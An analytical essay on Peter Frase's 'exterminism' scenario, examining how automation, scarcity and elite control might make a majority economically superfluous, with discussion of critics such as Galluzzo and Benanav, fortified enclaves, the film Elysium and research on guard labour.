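# Peter Frase's "exterminism" scenario: surplus populations, guard labour and fortified enclaves

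## Frase's fourth future and what it assumes

The American sociologist Peter Frase described four possible societies after capitalism and called the bleakest "exterminism". In it, machines do the work, ecological limits mean that not everyone can have a high standard of living, and a rich minority controls the available resources. Frase argued that because this minority has no use for other people's labour, such a society would tend towards letting the majority die or killing them.

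Frase is a statistical consultant and sits on the editorial board of Jacobin, an American socialist magazine. He calls himself a lapsed academic sociologist on his website. His publisher, Verso, lists him as a doctoral candidate at the City University of New York Graduate Center.

The idea first appeared in *Four Futures*, an essay Frase published in Jacobin in December 2011, around the time of the Occupy Wall Street protests. Frase drew on Rosa Luxemburg, the revolutionary socialist who, at the start of the First World War, revived Friedrich Engels's line about a choice between socialism and barbarism. Frase described two kinds of socialism and two kinds of barbarism. He later expanded the essay into a short book, *Four Futures: Life After Capitalism* (2016), with a chapter on each future.

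### One premise and two open questions

Frase begins by taking labour out of the problem. Writers on post-capitalist economies, he observes in the essay, mostly worry about how people would organise work without bosses. He assumes that difficulty away by extending capitalism's trend towards automation to its logical end, an economy that needs no human labour at all. (Whether automation is in fact replacing workers is a separate dispute.)

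An economy of that kind could exist in very different societies, and Frase thinks two factors decide which. The material factor is whether the Earth can supply enough energy and raw materials to give everybody a high standard of living. He counts damage to the climate and ecosystems as scarcity, alongside shortages of things like oil or iron ore. The political factor is whether people share the wealth as equals or an elite controls everyone else's access to it. Together, the two factors give four combinations.

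| Future | Conditions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Communism | Abundance, equality | People take what they need from the machines and work only at what they find worth doing. |
| Rentism | Abundance, hierarchy | Owners of patents and copyrights charge for access to things that anyone could copy almost freely. |
| Socialism | Scarcity, equality | A democratic state plans consumption so that nobody uses more than a fair share of energy and materials. |
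| Exterminism | Scarcity, hierarchy | The rich keep the machines and the remaining resources, and leave the majority to die or kill it. |

Frase's essay assumes full automation in all four futures, though some reviewers have blurred this point. Frank Pasquale, in Commonweal (2017), writes as if the two scarcity futures might come about because automation falters, and Adam Szetela (2020), reviewing the book for the journal Cultural Logic, describes Frase's socialism as a world that still needs human labour. Frase says of the socialist future that "we still assume the replicator", the *Star Trek* device that makes any object on request, but the material and energy it uses are scarce. The book seems to be less strict about full automation, since its socialist chapter includes a large state project to mobilise labour as well as resources. Exterminism, however, depends on full automation, because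 a rich minority that still needed workers would have a reason to keep them alive.

### Why scarcity and hierarchy together

In the first case, resources are short but people are equal. Frase imagines that everyone would receive a wage as a human right, use it to buy a quota of energy and materials, and perhaps trade consumption permits with others. Regions and generations, for instance, would still have plenty to fight about, but no class would be able to shut another out.

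In rentism, Frase's scenario of abundance controlled by an elite, the owners no longer need the majority as workers but still need them as customers, because their income consists of licence fees. Supplying these customers costs the owners next to nothing. Frase regards the dependence on customers as rentism's central weakness, because people without jobs cannot pay fees. He expects the rulers to look for ways to prop up demand, such as a guaranteed income, make-work or consumer debt.

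Scarcity removes that last protection. In *Futures Shaped by Automation and Catastrophe*, an interview with Mark Karlin for the news site Truthout, Frase explained that charging for access works only if the supply of goods can be arbitrarily large. If a decent life for the masses would lower the living standards of the elite, then supporting anyone outside the elite leaves it worse off, and it gets no labour or fees in return. The poor become "merely a danger and an inconvenience", a phrase Szetela quotes from the book.

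The link between scarcity and extermination is looser than it looks in the table. Frase uses "scarcity" to mean that the planet cannot give everyone the living standard of today's rich, which is a fairly mild condition. Even a world far short of that standard could have enough to feed and house everybody, so scarcity by itself does not require anyone to die. The deaths happen because an elite puts its own comfort ahead of other people's survival and has the power to act on that preference.

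Frase also argues, under rentism, that the rich want status and power over others as well as goods, but he mostly drops this motive afterwards. Nobody can spend a billion dollars on themselves, he notes, yet hedge fund managers who make that much in a year come back for more. He even suggests that the rich might hire crowds of servants they don't need, as a mark of rank. It's hard to see why that desire would disappear when resources ran short, and it gives an elite some reason to keep at least part of the majority around. Frase does hedge his claim, calling exterminism the most plausible trajectory for an unequal society under scarcity and considering gentler courses, such as buying off the poor or hiding from them, before he gets to killing.

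Frase's two "barbarisms", the hierarchical futures, also assume that a minority can keep the machines to itself. A review on the blog of the P2P Foundation, which promotes peer-to-peer production, calls both "utterly implausible" because it rejects this assumption. The reviewer argues that if small machine tools running open designs become very cheap, people whom the rich have locked out can produce for themselves, with perhaps fifteen hours of work a week, and would not need the rich.

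This is a strong point against rentism, since the rentist elite controls little except patterns that people can copy. It is weaker against exterminism, because even a cheap machine needs energy, materials and space, which the scenario assumes are scarce and in the hands of the rich. The reviewer replies that renewable energy and closed-loop recycling would solve most shortages. That may be right, but it denies that scarcity will persist, and without scarcity Frase would not predict exterminism either.

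### Ideal types and "social science fiction"

Frase offers the four societies as ideal types, not forecasts. He uses the term in the essay and credits it to the sociologist Max Weber in the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung's interview *We Can Be Certain That Capitalism Will End*. An ideal type is a model deliberately simplified to show how something works. Frase's precedent is *Capital*, in which Marx analysed a purely capitalist society that no country has ever matched. He concedes that his own portraits leave out most of the mess of history and that both axes are scales with many points in between. He thinks of the four as roads that people might start down without ever reaching the end, and he describes the ends to help people choose a road.

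The book adds fiction to the method, which Frase calls "social science fiction", and starts each chapter from a story. It uses *Star Trek* to illustrate communism and the film *Elysium* to illustrate a walled-off elite. The essay had used another film, *In Time*, in which the rich live for ever while everyone else dies at 25 unless they can beg, borrow or steal more time. Frase reads it as a story about the road to exterminism, because its workers survive only as long as the rich need their labour. He wants such stories to present a worked-out social world, in which a reader can follow what a given technology does under given property relations. In Chardronnet's interview *Peter Frase* (2017), he described the exercise as comparing the same machines in a society where everyone has access to them and in one that keeps today's distribution of wealth and power.

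Corporate planners often cross two variables to get four scenarios. Duncan Green (2018), in *Book Review*, a post for an Oxfam blog, says he has found the usual results dull, but he thinks Frase's version is better because one of its axes is political. The New Inquiry's *The End Is Always Near* is more guarded, arguing that two axes give clarity but leave out every future that depends on something else and hide hard questions of political tactics.

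The same reviewer finds exterminism the most familiar of the four futures, and Frase told Karlin that many of his readers think it the most plausible. I'd put little weight on that as evidence, because Frase built the scenario by exaggerating things that already exist, so it was bound to look familiar. In a review that e-flux excerpted as *Four possible futures*, the legal scholar Jedediah Purdy saw both the strength and the weakness of this method in exterminism. He pointed to the Black neighbourhoods of northern American cities that lost their industry as a sign that something like it had already begun. Elsewhere in the review he called it "a somewhat hysterical dystopia", a line that Verso prints on its page for the book.

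### The objection to assuming full automation

The literary scholar Anthony Galluzzo made the sharpest attack on the method in *Utopia as Method, Social Science Fiction, and the Flight from Reality* (2017), a review for the journal boundary 2. He focuses on what Frase calls "the strongest assumption possible", that machines can take over all the work of production. Galluzzo thinks this lets Frase skip the questions that a social analysis ought to answer.

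Some of those questions are technical. Galluzzo reads Frase as expecting total automation within about 25 years, and objects that he relies on a business press that has made similar promises for nearly a century. Others are ecological. Automating everything would multiply the demand for energy, materials and places to put waste, so it is unclear why automation and abundance should go together. Frase likens 3D printers to replicators, but a printer only shapes the material someone feeds into it.

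Galluzzo's most basic objection is that Frase treats machines as neutral equipment whose effects depend on who owns them. Galluzzo cites the historian David Noble, who traced the numerically controlled machine tools of the post-war factory to an effort to strip workers of skill and bargaining power. If class conflict shapes a technology from the design stage, an author can't first assume the technology and then ask what class society will do with it. Galluzzo allows that a novelist may stipulate whatever he likes, but Frase presents his fictions as social analysis. Aaron Benanav, in an excerpt from *Automation and the Future of Work* on PopMatters, makes a similar complaint about automation theorists in general, who presuppose full automation and then ask how society must adapt. He would rather start from the freer world that people want and work back from there.

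Frase had given his reason in the book, in a line Galluzzo quotes. He wanted "to avoid long-standing debates about post-capitalist organization of the production process". He makes the rest of his case in the book's introduction, which Truthout excerpted as *Will Automation Benefit Humanity and the Planet, or a Tiny Elite?* He complains there that popular books on automation discuss robots at length and leave out class struggle, although who gains from the robots depends on who owns them. Granting the technologists their whole premise lets him reach that argument quickly. He is not dogmatic about the premise, and told Karlin that workers might yet move into some new kind of employment, as they did when farming and then manufacturing shed jobs. Gabriel Carlyle (2017) calls the prospect of mass automation "genuinely debatable" in his Peace News review, *Peter Frase, Four Futures*, but still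 finds the "deliberately hyperbolic" assumption worth making.

This seems a good enough defence of the four-way comparison. Model-builders ordinarily hold one variable fixed to see what the others do, and doing so doesn't commit Frase to a date. Galluzzo's ecological point counts mainly against communism and rentism, which need machines to deliver plenty for all. In exterminism, Frase already assumes that resources are short, and the machines have to serve only a few.

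But exterminism depends more on the assumption of full automation than the other futures do. Communism would still be recognisable if a tenth of the work remained, and Frase himself says that small collectives could do any leftover labour. If a tenth remained in exterminism, the people doing it could refuse to work, which would give them leverage over the rich. Full automation makes the elite indifferent to whether the majority lives, so Galluzzo's doubts about automation also cast doubt on the scenario itself.

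### Thompson's word and Frase's use of it

Frase took the name "exterminism" from the English historian and peace campaigner E. P. Thompson (1980), who coined it for the nuclear arms race in *Notes on Exterminism, the Last Stage of Civilization*, published in New Left Review. NATO had decided the previous December to station cruise missiles in Western Europe, and Thompson wanted to explain why the arsenals kept growing long after each side could destroy the other. By his figures, the United States and the Soviet Union together had 6,500 substantial nuclear weapons in 1960 and 14,200 in 1979, and were heading for about 24,000 strategic weapons by 1985 even under the limits of the SALT II arms treaty.

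Thompson did not think anyone had planned this. Laboratories worked on weapons decades ahead of their use, the armed services competed for budgets, contractors wanted orders, rulers on both sides came to need an enemy, and each bloc's advances spurred the other. Marx had written that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill one with the industrial capitalist. Thompson asked what kind of society comes from mills that grind out the means of extermination. He answered in the second part of the essay by defining exterminism as those features of a society's economy, politics and ideology that push it in a direction "whose outcome must be the extermination of multitudes".

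Frase acknowledges in the essay that Thompson had "a different dystopia" in mind. He keeps Thompson's idea that the ordinary working of a society carries it towards mass death, as well as Thompson's attention to what a new technology makes possible, but he changes nearly everything else. Thompson's exterminism "does not exploit a victim: it confronts an equal", and since both sides would perish, he insisted that it was a human issue and not a "class issue". Frase's version is a class issue throughout, because one side owns the machines and the other has little to threaten it with except its numbers.

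Thompson quotes the socialist writer Peter Sedgwick, who had remarked that ruling circles would hardly plot their own annihilation. Frase's scenario removes that restraint, because its rulers expect to survive unharmed. Frase also uses the word "exterminism" more broadly, for a whole type of society on a level with communism and socialism. Thompson had compared it to militarism, a trait that capitalist and Soviet societies could share, and denied that he had found a new mode of production.

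Frase gives two accounts of whether exterminism would be intentional. Thompson ruled out any "criminal foresight" in the main actors, whereas Frase's essay arrives at a "genocidal war of the rich against the poor", which somebody would have to decide to wage. Yet Frase told Karlin that the deaths might equally come from malign neglect, with people left to die in resource wars, climate disasters and untreated epidemics without any open policy of killing them. This version of exterminism needs no more planning than Thompson's arms race did.

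## Why an elite might stop needing workers

Frase starts with the source of workers' power over their employers. Under capitalism, he writes in the Jacobin essay, workers and employers have opposing interests but depend on each other. Workers need employers because they don't own the land, factories or software they would need to make a living by themselves, and employers need workers to run the factories.

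Workers have power because employers depend on them. An employer can replace one person who walks out, but if the whole workforce walks out, production stops and the employer loses money until they return. Frase quotes the line "without our brain and muscle not a single wheel can turn" from the union song "Solidarity Forever". Employers therefore have a reason to settle, however little they care about their staff. They also have some reason to want workers fed, healthy and able to read, at least when replacements are hard to find.

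Owners with robots no longer need workers, but workers still need owners as much as before because they have nothing of their own to live on. Once nobody employs them, they can't put pressure on owners by striking. They may still have the vote, if it counts for something, and they can revolt. Frase concentrates on revolt, and expects the elite to fear that a large, poor and unneeded population will seize its property, an argument that doesn't assume the rich will become crueller than they are now.

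Frase told Karlin that for as long as employers have automated, workers have demanded a share of the gains through shorter hours, higher pay or a basic income. Workers can press these demands hardest while employers still need their labour, because they can withhold it. A labour movement that waited until machines could do everything would lose that leverage.

### The reserve army and the surplus population

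Capitalist economies have always left some people without work, but employers may still need them, unlike the unneeded majority in Frase's scenario. In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Marx called the unemployed and half-employed an "industrial reserve army" and thought employers gained from having one. Competition for jobs keeps wages down when business is slack, and firms can hire quickly, without bidding workers away from one another, when it picks up. If employers let these people starve, they would have to compete for fewer workers in the next boom, which would push up wages.

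The surplus population in exterminism, people whose labour the owners have no use for, does none of this. If a machine does a job for less than the price of a worker's food, the job no longer pays a wage that unemployed people could hold down by competing for it.

Marx did describe a group closer to Frase's. He counted people too old, sick or injured to work as a dead weight on the system, and observed that capitalists mostly shifted the cost of keeping them onto the working class and the lower middle class. In Frase's scenario nearly everyone is in that position, and there is no working class left to bear the cost. High unemployment alone is therefore a poor guide to whether exterminism is near, because employers may still need the unemployed.

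### How scarcity turns indifference into conflict

An elite that doesn't need people might still keep them alive if it could do so without giving anything up. When resources are scarce, keeping them alive can require the elite to consume less, as an example with invented figures (not Frase's) illustrates. Suppose that machines do all the work and that a society has 1,000 units a year of a fixed resource such as energy. Ten owners use 50 units each, and 990 other people need 1 unit each to live. Total demand is 1,490, so the society is 490 units short. If the owners keep their 500 units, 490 people go without. If everybody gets enough to live on, each owner is left with 1 unit.

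| Units available | Left for each owner if everyone else gets 1 | People who go without if owners keep 50 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 490 |
| 1,400 | 41 | 90 |
| 2,000 | 50, with 510 units spare | 0 |

With 2,000 units the conflict disappears, because the owners can supply everyone and give up nothing.

All three societies have enough to keep everyone alive. In the richest, 1,010 units remain after the others get their 990, or 101 for each owner. But even there, the shortage would return if the owners wanted more than that, for bigger houses or more machines. Scarcity in the sense Frase's argument requires therefore depends partly on how much the owners want.

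The result would also change if people had to work for the resource. Suppose the 990 dug it out by hand, each producing slightly more than 1 unit. Losing 490 of them would cut the supply roughly in half and leave the owners with less than before. Automation removes this protection because machines can maintain the supply without the workers.

### Redistribution

The first of the gentler courses Frase considers is to buy people off with welfare programmes, provided that resources aren't too short. He says this might not last, because it costs the rich, who could find themselves short of things again, and because it encourages people to ask for more, until the rich once again fear losing everything. According to Frase, this is essentially what happened at the height of the welfare state, when bosses began to worry about their profits and their control of the workplace.

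What the owners would have to give up matters more when the shortage is severe. In the 1,000-unit society, each owner would have to give up 49 of 50 units. With 1,400 units, each would give up 9, or 18%, and many rich people already pay a larger share of their income in tax. Frase notes in his discussion of rentism that each rich person would prefer the others to pay. The same obstacle applies here, so the rich may resist a tax that would make all of them safer.

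His point about rising demands is weaker. The employers who felt threatened after the war faced workers who could strike, often when unemployment was very low. People without jobs can't strike, so they would find it much harder to win further concessions after the first. Frase's historical example relies on a mutual dependence between employers and workers that his scenario removes. Riots could still force concessions, but they are riskier and less regular than union action.

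The record of welfare states also suggests that redistribution can last. Governments that turned against them from the 1980s onwards mostly trimmed benefits and tightened conditions, but kept the main programmes. These programmes support many people who do not work. In the United States, 59.3% of people aged 16 and over had a job in November, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Many of the rest are retired, ill, studying or looking after relatives, and they live on pensions, benefits, savings or somebody else's wage.

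Rich societies have supported people they don't employ for generations. But workers have reasons to support pensions, since their parents draw them and they expect to draw them too, and taxes on wages pay much of the bill. A fully automated economy would have no workers, so pensioners would have only their votes. A democracy might well go on paying, but Frase's scenario assumes that an elite controls the resources whatever the majority wants. The welfare state is therefore good evidence that automation and scarcity needn't lead to exterminism, but much weaker evidence of what a secure oligarchy would do.

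### Benanav's case against the premise

All of this assumes that machines can replace most workers. Aaron Benanav argued in 2019 that they were not doing so. He agreed with automation theorists that the world had too few jobs for the people who needed them, but blamed slow economic growth.

If output per worker in an industry rises by 3% a year and sales rise by 5%, the industry hires. If sales rise by only 1%, it cuts jobs, even though technology is improving no faster. Benanav thought that this had happened to manufacturing, which employed 22% of American workers in 1970 and 8% in 2017. Most people who lose such jobs can't afford to stay idle, so they take worse ones, and he expected lasting underemployment instead of mass unemployment. Because underemployed people still work for somebody, they are much closer to Marx's reserve army than to Frase's surplus population.

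Critics have raised two objections to Benanav's argument. *Swan Song of the Ultraleft*, in Sublation Magazine, argues that he considers the demand for labour but ignores the supply. Populations in rich countries are ageing and will in many cases shrink, and after the pandemic American employers complained of too few workers. A shortage would give workers more bargaining power, though only for as long as employers needed them. *Automation will not abolish work* (2021), in Workers' Liberty, points out that Benanav's theory is all economics and has almost nothing on the technology itself. This kept him from believing exaggerated claims, but it also leaves his argument vulnerable if the machines become much better.

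Benanav (2025), in *Is the AI Bubble About to Burst?*, held to his position after generative AI arrived. He noted that a 2013 forecast had judged 47% of American jobs vulnerable to automation, yet most of the occupations considered at risk had grown by 2020. He expected AI to bring de-skilling and surveillance. Employers often pay above the going rate when they can't watch their staff, he explained, and electronic monitoring lets them stop. If he is right, workers can lose much of their bargaining power and still have jobs, a slower route to the weakness Frase describes.

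Benanav later replied to the critic Evgeny Morozov in *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, published in The Ideas Letter. He wrote that productivity gains from AI were hard to show outside narrow uses, and that AI agents, systems that plan and carry out complex tasks by themselves, were "repeatedly announced but remain undelivered". His newest work, *Beyond capitalism* (Benanav, 2026), instead sets out how a country might replace investment for profit with democratic investment, one reform at a time.

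### Agents, jobs and robots in late 2026

His claim about agents no longer holds. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. That is a large increase in about a year, though the index covers only work that people do remotely on a computer.

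Employment has not changed to match. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put American unemployment at 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that economists had expected employers to add 90,000 jobs that month. About 4.5 million people were working part-time because they couldn't get full-time hours, which is the underemployment Benanav had in mind. The labour market is weak, but there is no sign of a population that employers have stopped needing.

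Economists disagree about whether AI explains any of the weakness. SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, finds little evidence of significant job losses from AI. Since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. Using payroll records, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson finds that employment of young workers in exposed occupations has fallen relative to that of other workers. He told Fortune (2026) that the effect remains when the technology industry is excluded, and his figures show it growing by about half a percentage point a month up to April 2026.

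Both findings could be true. A firm that stops hiring beginners and keeps its experienced staff hardly affects the overall unemployment rate for some time. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, payroll records are large enough to show changes within one age group, but the public survey is too small. The same review cites a study in which job advertisements in exposed occupations started falling in 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

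There are reasons to expect jobs to outlast the tasks that make them up. Tawil, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in April 2026, notes that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. The computer scientist Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expects future jobs to be radically different. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, consider futures ranging from gradual automation to the complete obsolescence of human labour and call the outcome highly uncertain.

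But people can have jobs without being needed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, reports an argument that most jobs will survive even very capable AI because they aren't worth automating. People in such jobs would earn a wage, and the employment figures would look healthy, but the economy would get by without them if they went on strike. Frase's argument is about whether workers have that kind of leverage, so low unemployment is weaker evidence against him than it seems.

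Physical work is a better reason for doubt, because an elite that wanted to live apart would need food, repairs and buildings, which software can't supply alone. According to Benanav, as of mid-2025 industrial robots were still concentrated in a few industries, mainly car making, and service robots were almost absent. Programming, fitting and maintaining a robot typically cost three times as much as the robot. Only large firms that made highly standardised goods could justify the expense.

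Such machines would poorly suit a small enclave, which would need many different things in small quantities. Better AI may make them cheaper, because programming is part of their cost. For now, though, the rich could probably do without many designers and programmers sooner than without plumbers, builders and farm workers.

### Two similar arguments about AI

Two 2025 works on advanced AI share Frase's central idea that people lose power when the powerful stop needing them. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) compare AI to oil. Governments that live on oil money often neglect their citizens because their income doesn't depend on taxing a productive population. If AI did most of the work, companies and states could likewise depend less on people for their income, and would have less reason to invest in them.

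Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply the idea well beyond employment. States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and cultures have needed people to create and pass on ideas. These needs gave ordinary people influence, often without anybody intending it, and AI could weaken all of them at once. Frase says little about these other needs, although a government that needed soldiers would have a reason to keep its population alive even if employers no longer needed workers.

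Neither argument requires scarcity or a hostile elite. Frase's conflict over resources disappears in the 2,000-unit society, but Drago and Laine would still see a danger, because being easily able to support everyone doesn't give the owners a reason to do it. Kulveit and colleagues describe firms and governments that hand more and more decisions to AI because their competitors do, until people can no longer steer the result. The owners of the machines could then lose control along with everyone else, whereas Frase's elite stays in charge throughout.

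Because these arguments assume less, they apply to more possible futures, but they are also weaker evidence that an elite would kill people. A government that doesn't need its people may neglect them or pay them. Norway, which Drago and Laine treat as an exception to the oil pattern, had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has used the revenue for the public.

Drago and Laine also differ from Frase about the remedy. They want stronger democratic institutions, and AI that makes people more productive so that the powerful keep needing them. Frase would make the machines common property, so that nobody's survival depended on being useful to an owner.

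## Fortified enclaves and the people who guard them

Frase writes in his Jacobin essay that if the rich won't pay to keep everyone else content, they may "run away and hide". He takes his description from the sociologist Bryan Turner, who wrote in 2007 of an "enclave society". Turner argued that, alongside the ever freer movement many of his colleagues saw in globalisation, governments and other bodies were working hard to "immobilize flows of people, goods and services" with walls, paperwork and legal exclusions.

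An enclave in this sense can lock people in as well as out, and Frase's list includes ghettos, prisons and quarantines alongside gated communities and private islands. He calls the result an "inverted global gulag". The Soviet gulag was a set of camps scattered across a country where most people lived outside them, whereas in Frase's version the rich live inside small islands of wealth and the misery is everywhere else. Penning people into ghettos would take much more guarding than securing a private island, which has only one perimeter, because the rich would have to police places where they don't live.

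Frase's evidence that this has begun comes from the journalist Christian Parenti, whose book *Tropic of Chaos* (2011) describes a "catastrophic convergence" of climate disruption, inequality and failing states, each making the others worse. In north-west Kenya, for example, Parenti found herders fighting over cattle and water with guns left over from the region's wars as droughts became harsher. The state was too weak to stop them. He expected rich countries to respond with what he called the politics of the armed lifeboat, keeping the victims out by force while doing little about the causes. He thought this would fail because no amount of walls and weapons could protect half the planet from the collapse of the other half.

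Frase adds that "the rich", in global terms, includes many workers in rich countries. This makes enclaves easier to recognise, since a rich country with a hard border counts as one. But such a country is further from exterminism, because its employers still need its workers and most of its adults can vote. Tight borders are evidence that rich societies will shut out poor foreigners, even when some die as a result, but they are much weaker evidence about whether an elite would abandon people in its own country.

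### Private cities and bunkers

A small group of the very rich might also prefer to leave their fellow citizens. Frase cites a 2013 speech in which the technology entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan urged a Silicon Valley audience to build a society outside the United States, run by technology, that people could choose to join. Srinivasan drew on the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between two responses to an unsatisfactory institution, trying to change it (voice) and leaving it (exit). Frase argues that exit appeals to the rich because they no longer have to bargain with anybody. Srinivasan presented his proposal as an experiment that would leave everyone else free to carry on as before.

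In *Guards, Workers, Machines* (2014), a post on his website, Frase also illustrated exterminism with a more literal enclave. He cited a Guardian article about Eko Atlantic, a new private city that developers were building behind a sea wall at Lagos, on land reclaimed from the ocean. Floods regularly hit Lagos's poor.

Several groups have since tried to put such ideas into practice. Srinivasan opened a "Network School" in 2024 in Forest City, a largely empty Malaysian development near Singapore. Próspera, a zone on the Honduran island of Roatán with its own regulations and low taxes, attracted American venture capital. In May 2025, voters at the Texas launch site of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, most of them connected with the company, approved its incorporation as the city of Starbase. The same year, lobbyists pressed the Trump administration for "freedom cities" on federal land, where companies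 would be exempt from many national rules. The market for shelters also grew. An American security firm, SAFE, was offering places in a luxury bunker network that it planned to open in 2026, and Mark Zuckerberg's estate in Hawaii has an underground shelter, which he has played down as a basement.

These examples show that some rich people want to live under their own rules, and that a few are preparing for a disaster. They are poor evidence that anyone can do without the rest of the population. Starbase exists because SpaceX employs thousands of people to build rockets there. Próspera wants residents and businesses, which makes it closer to a tax haven than to a fortress.

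Próspera also depends on governments. Honduras repealed the law behind the zone in 2022, and its Supreme Court ruled such zones unconstitutional in 2024. The company behind Próspera responded by claiming about $10.7 billion from the state in international arbitration. That claim relies on treaties, courts, and a Honduran government solvent enough to pay. In the collapse that Parenti describes, none of these would protect the zone, and its owners would need guards.

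In an April 2025 Guardian essay, *The rise of end times fascism*, Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor argued that billionaires planning private cities or bunkers have come to share an outlook with nationalists who want a fortified country. Both groups expect catastrophe and mean to save a chosen few. Klein and Taylor wrote that the fascists of the 1930s promised their followers a golden age after the bloodshed, whereas this movement offers only survival.

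Their account fills a gap in Frase's by explaining how an elite too small to win an election might still find popular support. It also changes the scenario, because a nationalist government has to offer its voters safety too, so nationality rather than class determines who is saved and who is abandoned.

### *Elysium* and its factories

Frase illustrates a completed enclave with Neill Blomkamp's film *Elysium* (2013), set in 2154. The rich live on a space station with clean air, robot servants and machines that cure any disease in seconds. Everyone else lives on a crowded, polluted Earth, where robots serve as police and parole officers. The station's defence secretary orders ships full of migrants to be shot down before they can land.

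The film strongly resembles exterminism, but its hero has a job. Max, played by Matt Damon, works on a production line in Los Angeles for the company that makes the robots. When a door jams, his foreman tells him to climb into a radiation chamber and fix it or be replaced, and he receives a fatal dose. The foreman can threaten Max because a reserve army of people want his job, but the company still needs somebody to do it.

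In both *The Hunger Games* and *Elysium*, the rich depend on the labour of the poor. Reviewers have missed this similarity. Commonweal contrasts exterminism with *The Hunger Games*, where the Capitol has to keep its provinces alive because it needs their labour, and finds the Earth of *Elysium* a closer match.

The film also differs from Frase's scenario on scarcity. At the end, a change to the station's software makes everyone on Earth a citizen, and the system immediately sends out ships loaded with medical machines, which were apparently ready all along. The rich had withheld something they could easily have shared, whereas in Frase's scenario sharing would make them noticeably poorer.

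Newsweek's *Just How Far Off is the Inequality Depicted in the Film 'Elysium'?* (2013) found the film less far-fetched than it looked, because "guard labor" had risen from about 6% of the American workforce in 1890 to 26% in 2002. Frase relies on the same research, so it matters what the figure includes.

### What counts as guard labour

The economists Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev developed the measure. Their paper *Guard Labor* (2004) starts from a model economy in which owners hire workers but can't write a contract that guarantees effort. Owners therefore pay supervisors to watch the workers, and pay wages high enough that workers fear losing their jobs. The threat of dismissal works only if some people are unemployed. But unemployment makes theft and confiscation more likely, so the state taxes profits to pay for police, prisons and an army.

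In this model, everyone who isn't a productive employee, an owner or someone raising children helps maintain the existing distribution of property. Bowles and Jayadev call all these people guard labour.

| Group | Why it counts | Share of the US labour force, or trend |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace supervisors | They watch other workers and can punish slack work | 0.8% in 1890, 15.7% in 2002 |
| Police, private guards, court and prison staff | They protect property and enforce the law | Fastest growth after 1948; private employers had 28% of them in 1890 and 47% in 2002 |
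| Armed forces, defence officials and arms makers | They defend or contest claims between states | Peak of 5.4% in 1966, 1.5% in 2002 |
| Unemployed people | The risk of joining them keeps workers in line | Includes an estimate of people who have given up looking |
| Prisoners | The threat of prison deters theft | Fastest growth after 1948 |

Supervisors were the hardest group to count. Bowles and Jayadev used an official dictionary of more than a thousand occupations and picked out those in which the main task is to supervise people. By this count, supervisors made up 11.7% of the labour force in 1979. They checked this against a 1980 survey, in which a similar share of workers, 10.6%, said that they both directed subordinates' tasks and could reward or punish them. Many of these people also train staff and solve technical problems, and Bowles and Jayadev accept that nearly every job mixes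 production with control.

Econlib (2007) objected that describing guard labour as police, private guards and soldiers was misleading when supervisors were the largest group. The objection is fair, and it affects the growth of guard labour even more than its size. Supervisors account for about 15 of the 20 percentage points by which guard labour grew between 1890 and 2002. Without them, the total roughly doubled, from about 5% to about 10%, and much of what remains is people out of work.

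Bowles and Jayadev used a narrower count in their 2014 New York Times article, *One nation under guard*. It includes security guards, police, soldiers, court and prison staff, defence officials and weapons makers, but leaves out supervisors, prisoners and the unemployed. In 2011 these workers numbered 5.2 million, or about 3.4% of the labour force. The share had risen fivefold since 1890, from an implied 0.7% or so. The older estimate rose only about fourfold because it started from a much larger base that included unemployed people, whose numbers show no upward trend like this.

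The narrow count of guard labour, which leaves out supervisors and the unemployed, is the relevant one for exterminism. Supervisors and the threat of unemployment exist to get work out of employees, so a society whose machines did all the work would need neither. Most of what Bowles and Jayadev measured in 2004 would disappear. The guards would remain, and in the United States today they are closer to one worker in thirty than one in four.

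### Inequality, drugs and the demand for guards

Frase reads the research as showing that a wider gap between rich and poor requires "more people to protect the haves from the have-nots". The first international comparison doesn't quite support him. Bowles and Jayadev found a correlation of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect fit) between guard labour and income inequality across rich countries. But they left out police and private guards because they lacked comparable figures. The correlation came almost entirely from supervisors, who made up 4.4% of the labour force in Sweden and about three times that share in the United States.

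The 2014 article is better evidence because it compares actual guards. Its graph covers 16 countries and, according to the economist Martin Hart-Landsberg, counts occupations ranging from police officers and jailers to parking enforcement workers and casino surveillance staff. More unequal countries employed more of these workers, and the United States ranked first in both inequality and guard employment. When the article also counts soldiers and weapons makers, the American share is four times Sweden's. Within the United States, unequal states such as New York and Louisiana employed twice as many security workers, relative to their labour force, as Idaho and New Hampshire.

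Bowles and Jayadev don't claim to have proved that inequality causes countries to employ more guards. Some countries leave more enforcement to ordinary people, so a country can have few guards and still enforce its rules firmly. They note that in Germany other pedestrians scold jaywalkers, whereas Americans call the police about a neighbour's noisy party.

In *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States*, Petach and Wilson (2024) studied commuting zones, groups of counties where people live and work. They found that guard labour rose from 19.5% of the labour force in 1950 to 29.4% in 2017. The share was higher where household incomes were more unequal and racial hostility was stronger, and lower where more workers belonged to unions. Where the share of supervisors grew, other workers' wages fell.

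This is good evidence that employers use supervision to hold down pay. But Petach and Wilson define guard labour as occupations devoted to extracting work from people, so their results concern a society that still needs workers. The same is true of the link with unions, since a union matters only to people with an employer.

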